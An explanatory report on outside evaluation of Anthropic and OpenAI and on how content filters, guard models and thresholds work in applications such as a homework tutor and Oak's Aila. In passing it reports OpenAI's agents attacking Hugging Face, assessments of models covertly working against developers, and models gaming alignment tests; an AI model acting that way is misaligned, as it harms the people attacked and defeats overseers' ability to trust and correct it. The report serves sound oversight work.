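METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but cautioned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves in informal polls as about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual speed doesn't translate directly into company-wide progress.

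Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. His argument is plausible, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

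*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was an earlier METR review, done under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen far more and lost most of its best evidence. Evaluators with wider access see more that a company will want to remove, so the public doesn't automatically learn more.

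METR's new position at Anthropic looks close to assurance level AAL-2, because METR can interview staff and has broad internal access. It falls short of AAL-3 because METR cannot see customer data or model architecture. Whether it fully reaches AAL-2 will depend on what METR does there, such as repeating Anthropic's tests and checking that the models it examines match those on sale.

### OpenAI's four assessors

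OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations may get access to saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
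| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no publication of results on models that only OpenAI uses |
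| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings to be public |

According to thezvi, who quotes the companies' announcements at length, Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

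Suppose an OpenAI employee told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning about a model. If no document recorded this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could publish that OpenAI had declined, but not the employee's account. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company considerable power over whether Apollo can publish undocumented facts that employees remember.

Access to those employees is limited as well. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain staff in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read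 the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen these relationships over time, and says that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. Both sides may be right. Apollo can probably learn a great deal about hidden misbehaviour in models from training data and monitoring records, but it doesn't have the employee-like access that Altman promised.

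Three former OpenAI safety researchers say the company is retreating from that promise. OpenAI had recently fired all three, so they may have a grievance, but they also knew the subject well. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. thezvi notes that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three over information sharing in an outside safety collaboration, and worries that this could deter others from talking to evaluators. Even employees approved to talk to them might well become cautious.

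The choice of what to assess is a more basic limitation. thezvi points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The assessors have some of the access expected at assurance level AAL-2, but that level also requires a broader look at the company's practices. OpenAI says that reports will follow, and these will show how much the terms matter in practice.

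### The dispute over independence

Evaluators had set out their own demands before either company announced its terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, has signatories who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It calls for the following:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and don't make payment depend on the findings.
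- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, their access and the terms of their work, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
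- Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to the Forum's on access and publication. Its terms for SecureBio don't, because SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI has embedded a wider range of organisations than Anthropic, but its rules on staff contact clearly fall short of the Forum's.

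Publication was the hardest point in the negotiations. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published by The Indian Express, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although both had publicly endorsed editorial freedom in September. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The companies feared that evaluators could pass trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

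Evaluators can also hold back even when the developer has no veto. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI in the summer. They were first given two days on site, later extended to six over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

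The companies choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to remain agreeable, and financial ties can have the same effect. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period when people move between auditing and industry. Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

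Goodfire's independence is doubtful. thezvi thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. Helping OpenAI find faults during training may make its models safer, but work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers is weak assurance for anyone else.

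Even when a developer cooperates, a small team of evaluators can review only so much. UA.News reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners and procedures established over decades. He expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with documents and to leave many unread.

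The Hugging Face investigation supports him. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report described these agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An evaluator who relies on AI to read the evidence may also share the blind spots of the technology being evaluated.

Secrecy can also help evaluators, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its model to answer them well. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI and Google in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. The Google DeepMind researchers behind it expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Hiding the prompts wouldn't help evaluators get access to staff or documents, but it removes one way a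 company could influence a result.

### What there is to audit against

OpenAI is right that standards hardly exist. Accountants can check a company's books against accounting rules, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI evaluators have no equivalent for judging whether people could lose control of an AI system. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She points out that companies don't usually make structured claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that no one has settled how to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may also score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them.

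Cotra concludes that the evidence should be public, so that many researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. Her argument makes the redactions in METR's November report look worse. If the right method were already known, a trusted evaluator could apply it privately and publish the result. Because it isn't known, hiding the evidence also prevents others from improving how evaluators interpret it. But Cotra's approach would do little to address McCandlish's concern that the evidence could help competitors go faster.

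The US government has so far left the details of independent evaluation to the companies. In late September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document contains four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Anthropic says the companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls.

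According to Reuters, the Accord doesn't specify how evaluators should work, who should choose them or what they may publish. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. OpenAI could therefore present its November programme as fulfilling the Accord while critics complained that the programme broke Altman's separate, more demanding promise. Some states are going further. An Illinois law, for example, will require audits of the largest developers from 2028.

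### Outside testing of applications

All these arrangements concern companies that train models. Products that others build on those models get much less outside scrutiny, although pupils and programmers use these products directly.

In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by Singapore's government, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired specialist testing firms with more than a dozen organisations that used generative AI. One application was a hospital tool that summarised medical reports. Each pair worked out which risks mattered for its application and then designed tests for them.

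In the pilot, general benchmarks were a poor guide to whether a particular product worked safely. Suitable test data seldom existed, so testers often had to create it. Checking only the final answer could hide the source of an error, so testers sometimes needed to look at intermediate steps, such as the documents an application had retrieved. People also had to check the AI graders, as with developers' own tests. The pilot consisted of case studies with organisations that had volunteered, so its results don't show how safe AI applications are in general.

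The homework tutor would need the same kind of testing. Testers could ask it questions like those real pupils ask, then check whether it retrieved the right textbook page, whether its filter stopped dangerous replies and whether the reply helped the pupil learn. None of OpenAI's four assessors will do this, and METR's staff at Anthropic can't see the conversations in which the tutor goes wrong.

Access is less of an obstacle here than with model developers, because application auditors need little of it, perhaps only an ordinary account. The difficulties are that someone must pay for the work, there are many products, and results go out of date when a builder changes its prompt or model. Few small builders are likely to commission such tests unless their customers ask for them. A school can at least ask whether anyone outside the company has tested the tutor itself, when, and which model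 and filters it was using at the time.

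## How do application-level content filters work, and how often do they err?

Few small builders can afford outside testing, but any builder can put a content filter around the model it rents. Most rent or download a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, instead of writing one from scratch. They then decide how readily it should flag text and what the application does with flagged text.

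### One message through the homework tutor

Suppose a pupil asks the homework tutor what happens if you mix bleach and vinegar. The pupil could be doing chemistry homework, about to clean a bathroom, or hoping to hurt somebody. The application first runs an input check, which usually combines fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases, with a classifier. It sends the question to the model only if the question passes this check.

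If the question passes, the application adds the system prompt, and perhaps a page from the chemistry textbook, and sends everything to the model. The system prompt may state that the users are children and that answers about dangerous substances need a warning. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that a prompt can't guarantee the behaviour it requests. A model told to tutor may start with well-judged hints and drift towards explanations that are too advanced.

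The model may refuse, or the model developer's classifiers may intervene. Otherwise an output check examines the reply, and the application can show, block or rewrite it, add a warning, or send it to a person such as a teacher. For the bleach question, a short answer with a warning is probably best, since a pupil who gets no answer may try the experiment.

The checks work better when they share information. *SafeShield* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind built around small language models. Its input check admits any message that matches a list of harmless patterns. Otherwise, either a rule or a classifier for attacks can reject the message. This order reduces false alarms, but a harmful message that matches a harmless pattern skips the other checks. Before the model answers, the system chooses a policy for that type of question and looks for documents to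 support the answer. When the researchers withheld those documents from the output check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. The system also logs each decision, including approvals, so a builder can later find which step passed a bad reply.

Filters can also act too late. Many applications display a reply while the model is still producing it. OpenAI's free classifier returns scores for such a reply only when it is complete, according to the company's guide, *Moderation*, and by then the pupil may have read it. The builder can hold the text back, which makes the tutor feel slow, or use a classifier that works on partial text, such as a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). OpenAI's service can also return an error instead of scores. If the tutor's software treats a missing score as a pass, the tutor has no filter during an outage.

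### From text to scores to a decision

OpenAI's classifier scores content from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, such as harassment, violence and instructions for self-harm. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. Application builders choose the score at which to block content. In OpenAI's sample result for a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and graphic violence 0.38. A builder that blocks violence scores of 0.8 or higher would block this frame, but raising the threshold to 0.9 would let it through.

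Guard models are language models that developers have trained to judge text, and many of them answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Like any language model, a guard model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a builder can calculate a score:

score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, but that doesn't mean three-quarters of messages with that score are harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on moderation questions and found all of them overconfident. The usual correction divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, which the builder fits on examples with known answers. The best constant for Llama-3.1-8B was 9, which turns a confidence of 99% into about 62%. The correction makes scores easier to interpret, but it leaves the order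 of the messages and the model's original verdicts unchanged, so the model makes just as many mistakes.

Cloud companies usually offer a few levels instead of a continuous score, and what the levels measure varies by company. Microsoft grades severity, from safe through low and medium to high. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Amazon's filter grades confidence, from none to high. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." A filter that grades confidence could reasonably rate the same sentence high, because it is plainly an insult.

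Microsoft's and AWS's settings run in opposite directions. Choosing "high" on Microsoft's scale blocks only the worst content, while raising the filter strength on AWS blocks more. A tutor company that moved from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to AWS's Bedrock and copied its settings could end up with a very different filter.

### Types of filter and who sets the rules

| Type | Example | Who defines the categories | Default | Who sets the threshold |
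|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation API | OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI | OpenAI's own flag | OpenAI for the flag; the builder if it uses the scores |
| Configurable cloud filter | Azure content filters, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | The cloud company, with some additions by the builder | Usually medium | The builder, in a few steps |
| Open guard model | Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard | The guard's maker | The guard's verdict | The builder, if it uses the probabilities |
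| Model that applies a written policy | gpt-oss-safeguard | The builder | None | The builder, mainly through its wording |
| Rule framework | NeMo Guardrails | The builder, through the classifiers it connects | Ready-made rules | The builder, in its own rules |

A moderation API is the quickest to set up, but *AprielGuard* (2025) criticises such services for fixed policies that are hard to adapt to a particular application. OpenAI advises builders to treat its moderation scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block, because even a good refusal can be flagged if it discusses something harmful. OpenAI doesn't publish the score at which it flags content, and one user complains in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on its developer forum, that builders have to guess it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the classifier, so a threshold that suits the tutor in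 September may need adjusting by January.

A builder who uses a cloud filter should read its definitions as well as its default setting. Microsoft's default blocks text of medium severity or above in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The company's examples of low-severity self-harm include a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice, so the default lets that message through. The tutor shouldn't shut out a child who asks for help, but letting the message through also means that the filter won't alert anyone.

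The same default may be too strict for history lessons. Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes historical references to genocide and the Holocaust, even when the text doesn't endorse them. If the classifier follows that definition, a pupil's question about Auschwitz would get an error message. The tutor company would probably want to block less violence than the default and to handle self-harm separately. It should also check that a filter is running, because Microsoft doesn't offer filtering for some types of model in its catalogue.

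On Bedrock, a builder can set different filter levels for prompts and replies and choose whether to block content or only detect it, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. The default level for harmful content in Amazon's console is medium, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page from the cloud-management software company Turbot. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) says builders can also use Amazon's filter with models that run elsewhere. The tutor company could therefore change its model supplier and keep its filter. But it can't fine-tune the threshold much, because neither Azure nor Bedrock gives builders explicit scores, according to *Poly-Guard* (2025).

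Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are early examples of open guard models, which builders can download and run on their own machines. A tutor company that does this doesn't need to send children's messages to a separate moderation service. Later models include Llama Guard 4, IBM's Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, which adds a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe" so that each builder can decide how to treat doubtful cases.

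According to *TWGuard* (2026), users of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard must supply a written safety policy, whereas other guards come with a template. The tutor company could therefore include a rule against writing a pupil's whole essay, which none of OpenAI's 13 moderation categories covers. But nobody else will have tested that policy, so the company has to test whether the model applies it sensibly.

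NeMo Guardrails, from the chip company NVIDIA, lets builders write rules that connect other tools. In an example from NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, the application refuses to respond if OpenAI's classifier flags a message or if the violence score exceeds 0.5. The builder sets the 0.5 cut-off, but OpenAI's classifier produces the score. Ramnauth and colleagues note that the protection from such a framework depends on how reliable each connected check is, and that many checks can slow the application.

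### What a threshold trades

When harmful messages are rare, most of a fairly accurate filter's flags can be false alarms. Suppose the tutor receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. So it stops 90 harmful messages, misses 10 and raises 999 false alarms. Only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are correct.

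The filter's overall accuracy is 99%, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, because 99,900 of the 100,000 messages are harmless.

Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. The lenient and strict settings below use invented but plausible rates for the same filter:

| Setting | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |
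| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| Strict: catches 97%, wrongly flags 5% | 97 | 3 | 4,995 | 2% |

Going from lenient to middle costs about 45 extra false alarms for each additional harmful message caught. Going from middle to strict costs about 571. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a miss and a false alarm each do. Hu expresses the choice as a formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

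Here π is the share of messages that are harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example π is 0.001, so the strict setting is better than the middle one only if λ is above 571. If misses and false alarms count equally (λ = 1) and no more than 5% of messages are harmful, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest weighted error of the six freely downloadable general-purpose models in Hu's comparison, although it missed 54% of harmful content. A builder that doesn't decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm could therefore choose a very poor filter for children.

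The tutor's response to a flag affects λ. If a flag only adds a line about where to find help, 4,995 false alarms may be tolerable. If each flag goes to a teacher who spends a minute on it, even the middle setting takes about 18 hours of work a day. The company might reasonably use a strict setting, which flags more, for adding the line and a more lenient one for alerting staff.

This arithmetic also affects how to read published comparisons. Many report an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful content caught. On a test set that is half harmful, the middle setting would have an F1 score of 94%. In the tutor's traffic, the same filter at the same threshold would score 15%.

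### Measured misses and false alarms

Hu provides one of the clearest independent comparisons, because it reports the two errors separately and uses the same items for every system. It draws about 1,400 items from seven existing test collections, roughly half of them harmful. These are the results for some of the general-purpose models:

| Model | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
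| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |

When used as content filters, Llama flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents, and OLMo passed a statement that disabled children shouldn't be allowed in public schools. An AI tutor that relied on Llama would block a pupil who wanted to talk about coming out, while one that relied on OLMo would let through a classmate's cruel remarks about disabled children.

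Guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, but some missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were on harms it wasn't designed to detect. A builder who assumes it covers every type of harm would leave an application exposed to the rest.

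Hu also tested whether having people review the doubtful cases would help. When a reviewer took the half of the items Gemma was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo, it was still 24.7%. Reviewing half of the tutor's messages would mean reading 50,000 a day, so the company could afford to review only a much smaller share.

These percentages don't directly predict error rates in a real product. Some of the harmless items come from collections that researchers designed to provoke false alarms, so ordinary homework questions should cause fewer. The items are all in English, and the guard models are older ones.

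A single filter can be much better at detecting some categories of content than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category a score that summarises performance across all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Sexual content scores 0.950, instructions for self-harm 0.673 and threatening harassment 0.637. A school might worry most about the two with the lowest scores. OpenAI published the sheet in June 2026, but the tests date from September 2024.

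Filters also differ in what they classify as harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which three guard models checked 257,210 sentences that had passed four simpler filters. One guard flagged 3,921 as unsafe and another flagged 10,800. The counts don't show which guard was right. Almost a quarter of Qwen3Guard's flags were for "politically sensitive topics", a category that could cause problems in a lesson on elections.

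### Languages, specialised subjects and long conversations

Published scores for languages other than English vary so much between papers that they are hard to use. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the guard model WildGuard has an F1 score of 93.9% in English and 17.3% in Arabic. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same model scores 82.2% in English and 78.0% in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 averages 41.7% across languages in *OpenGuardrails* and 63.3% in *YuFeng-XGuard*. *PGuard* (2026) reports that the best guard depends on the test and on whether the text is a prompt or a reply.

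All three comparisons come from teams presenting their own guard, which is another reason for caution. Microsoft says it trained and tested its text filters for the four harm categories in only eight languages, and that quality may vary in others. A school with many Arabic-speaking pupils would learn more from testing a filter on a hundred realistic messages in Arabic than from any of these averages.

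Specialised language can hide harm from a general filter. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so a request to hide one may be a request to mislead investors. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. On prompts, OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 0.5%, Azure's had 14.1% and Llama Guard 3 had 71.1%. With a score that low, OpenAI's service must have flagged almost none of the harmful prompts.

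The researchers' own filter scored highest, at 93.3%, after training on material similar to the test. OpenAI's categories also don't include unqualified professional advice, which the test counts as harmful. Some of the labels are debatable. One example labelled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting, which the researchers acknowledge isn't always illegal. The study is good evidence that general filters miss harms they weren't built for, but weaker evidence of how often professionals make such requests.

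Long conversations are harder still to filter. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that harm often builds up through replies that each look acceptable, and that most filters judge one message at a time. A tutor might reassure a lonely pupil every evening until the pupil stops talking to anyone else, and no single reply would trigger a flag. Ramnauth and colleagues propose a second model that monitors the whole interaction and can redirect it, and they have applied the idea in projects that include calming distressed pupils in schools. They don't claim absolute guarantees. Hu's figures don't cover long conversations because every item in that comparison is a single turn.

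False alarms also accumulate. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a pupil who sends 50 harmless messages has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, errors probably cluster, so a pupil doing a project on the Second World War would see many false alarms while some pupils would see none.

These tests don't show how well a filter resists someone trying to beat it, and determined users can defeat filters. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that controls that act while a model runs are ready only for users of low to medium capability.

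### How a builder can test its own application

There are no published figures for the tutor, so the tutor company has to produce its own. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) sets out a method that Goh, Khoo and colleagues developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and used on two public chatbots.

The builder first lists the risks that matter for its product. GovTech chose undesirable content, specialised advice and political content, the last because citizens expect a public service to be neutral. It wouldn't test a biology chatbot for medical advice, since such a chatbot has to discuss medical matters. Engineers, lawyers and product staff should all review the list. The builder should split a risk into finer types only where it would respond to them differently.

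Next, the builder writes prompts that might provoke each kind of failure. Each prompt should target one risk, resemble what real users write and reflect local language and customs. GovTech started with 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. A small company could start with a few hundred.

The tests should run on the whole application, with its system prompt, documents and filters in place, because users encounter all of these together. The tester sends a prompt and collects the reply without examining the application's internal steps. This shows what a pupil would see, but not whether the model or the filter prevented the harm. To find that out, the tutor company could also run Bedrock's filter in detect-only mode, counting the flags and trying several thresholds before any pupil gets a blocked message.

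A person or a model then has to judge the replies. Goh and colleagues found that a language model was the most effective judge of whether their chatbots had refused, but, like Anthropic, they recommend checking such judges against human ratings. They also suggest treating refusal as a practical sign of safety in some applications, such as a refund chatbot that shouldn't discuss self-harm at all. With a tutoring chatbot, a refusal can leave a distressed child without help, so the company should write down what a good reply contains and judge replies against that.

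The safety score is the share of replies that are safe. Goh and colleagues set no general pass mark because acceptable risk depends on the application. They suggest using the first result as a baseline and reviewing the failures by hand. Even if a test of 100 harmful prompts produces no failures, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 3%. An application with a poor score may still be acceptable to release if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, reduce the danger.

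The score doesn't measure usefulness, so the tutor company also needs to test a second set of ordinary messages and count how many the tutor wrongly blocks. This set should include sensitive topics such as genocide, puberty and explosives in mining. A thousand messages would give a rough estimate of a false-alarm rate near 1%. The company should rerun both sets whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the filter.

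Goh and colleagues worry that tests like these could shift work away from the companies that train the most capable models. They stress that application tests complement the developers' evaluations and don't replace them.

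## How are the layers arranged in a tutoring or lesson-planning tool?

Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free lesson materials to schools, faced most of these choices when it built Aila, an AI assistant that helps teachers in England plan lessons. Aila opened to the public in September 2024. It writes materials for pupils aged 5 to 16, but pupils don't use it directly as they would the homework tutor.

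### Aila's four added safeguards

Aila launched on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with its own refusal training and filters. Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools*, explain that Oak didn't think these were enough for schools, so it added four safeguards: a detailed system prompt, a check on what the teacher types, a separate AI agent that checks what Aila writes, and review by the teacher.

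Oak used the prompt to set out what a good lesson looks like and what suits each age, subject and topic. If a teacher asks for a lesson on cannabis, Aila should draw on the health curriculum for 11- to 16-year-olds and cover the drug's effects and the legal and social consequences of using it. The input check screens mainly for attempts to manipulate the model. A flagged message never reaches GPT-4o, and Oak blocks users who trigger the check repeatedly.

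The moderation agent sees the text that Aila has produced, but neither Oak's instructions nor the teacher's request. Someone who invents a good excuse for wanting bomb-making instructions might get past GPT-4o, but the agent never reads the excuse. It places the text in one of three categories:

- **Safe:** suitable for pupils of the stated age.
- **Content guidance:** suitable, but the teacher may need to take care. Examples include practical activities, upsetting language, discrimination, nudity and violence.
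- **Toxic:** unsuitable for any classroom, such as encouragement of self-harm or instructions for making weapons.

The agent also scores each section of the lesson from 1 to 5, where 5 means no concern. If a section scores below 5 for content guidance, the teacher sees a note about the sensitive material. If it scores below 5 for toxic content, even a 4 for a mild doubt, Aila blocks the lesson, ends the session and alerts Oak's AI team. The teacher can't reopen the lesson and can lose access to Aila after repeated attempts.

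Oak deliberately made the agent oversensitive, preferring unnecessary blocks to missed harm, because an AI grader's verdicts on the same material sometimes vary and some of the pupils are only five. Oak intends to reduce the false alarms over time. This choice is easier to defend for Aila than it would be for the tutor, because a teacher whose lesson on drugs is blocked can plan it by hand, while a pupil whose question about drugs is blocked may have nobody else to ask.

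Oak expects teachers to check the content before and after downloading it, but Clark and colleagues give no data on how well teachers do this. According to the government's transparency record for Aila, *Oak National Academy*, the tool is meant to reduce teachers' workload, yet a teacher who is short of time may well skim the lessons. Urquhart (2026), in *Choosing AI for your school?*, a post on Oak's website, reports that some trainee teachers worried about relying on AI before they had learned to plan lessons themselves. Those trainees would probably also be the least able to spot a bad lesson.

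### Testing Aila and changing it

Before the launch, Oak ran the agent on lessons that its subject experts had labelled for sensitive content and adjusted it until its results matched their labels. Oak also took part in several red-teaming exercises. After the launch, it tested the safeguards on 45,000 lessons that users had created and on more than 1,000 others that Aila had written without any teacher's input.

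Without a teacher to steer it, Aila produced the most school-appropriate version of each topic, so Oak couldn't rely on the second set of lessons alone. The reviews also revealed difficult cases, such as lessons on events after GPT-4o's training data ended and topics that schools teach outside the national curriculum.

Tests on finished lessons can make Aila look more permissive than it is for teachers. In normal use, the agent checks each section as Aila writes it, so it may rate a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" toxic on the title alone, and Aila would then block it. The finished lesson might be a religious studies class for 15- and 16-year-olds about the ethics of such weapons, which is a legitimate exam topic. If Oak gives the agent the whole lesson at once, the agent may rate it only as content guidance. Oak now runs its tests section by section, as the live system does.

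Clark and colleagues publish no miss or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the agent works. But they have released Aila's code, its prompt and the set of more than 1,000 lessons, which another builder could use to test its own filter.

Aila seems to have become stricter on at least one subject since then. The original toxic category covered encouragement of self-harm, but by February 2026, according to Urquhart, Aila was blocking all lessons on self-harm because the subject needs specialist expertise. The basic arrangement seems unchanged, as Oak National Academy's undated help page, *Aila's safety guardrails*, lists the original four safeguards.

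### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out England's standards for AI products in schools. The standards are guidance, mainly for companies that supply schools. The department first published them in January 2025 and, on 19 January 2026, added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation, which extend well beyond harmful content.

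Many of the standards apply only to products that pupils use. The homework tutor would have to do the following:

- Filter harmful content throughout a conversation, taking account of its context and the pupil's age and needs. The filter should cope with other languages and common misspellings.
- Log prompts and replies, and alert school staff if a pupil seeks harmful content or reveals a possible safeguarding problem. The company must confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead, the person responsible for child protection, before the school starts using the product.
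- Begin with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt.
- Avoid posing as a person or a friend, and enforce time limits that only staff can lift.
- Look for signs of distress, such as a jump in night-time use or phrases like "no one will help", and direct the pupil to human support.

Other standards also cover teachers' tools. Both kinds of product need protection against jailbreaks, for example, and suppliers must test new versions or models before release. The tutor company is therefore officially expected to retest its product when it switches to a newer Claude model.

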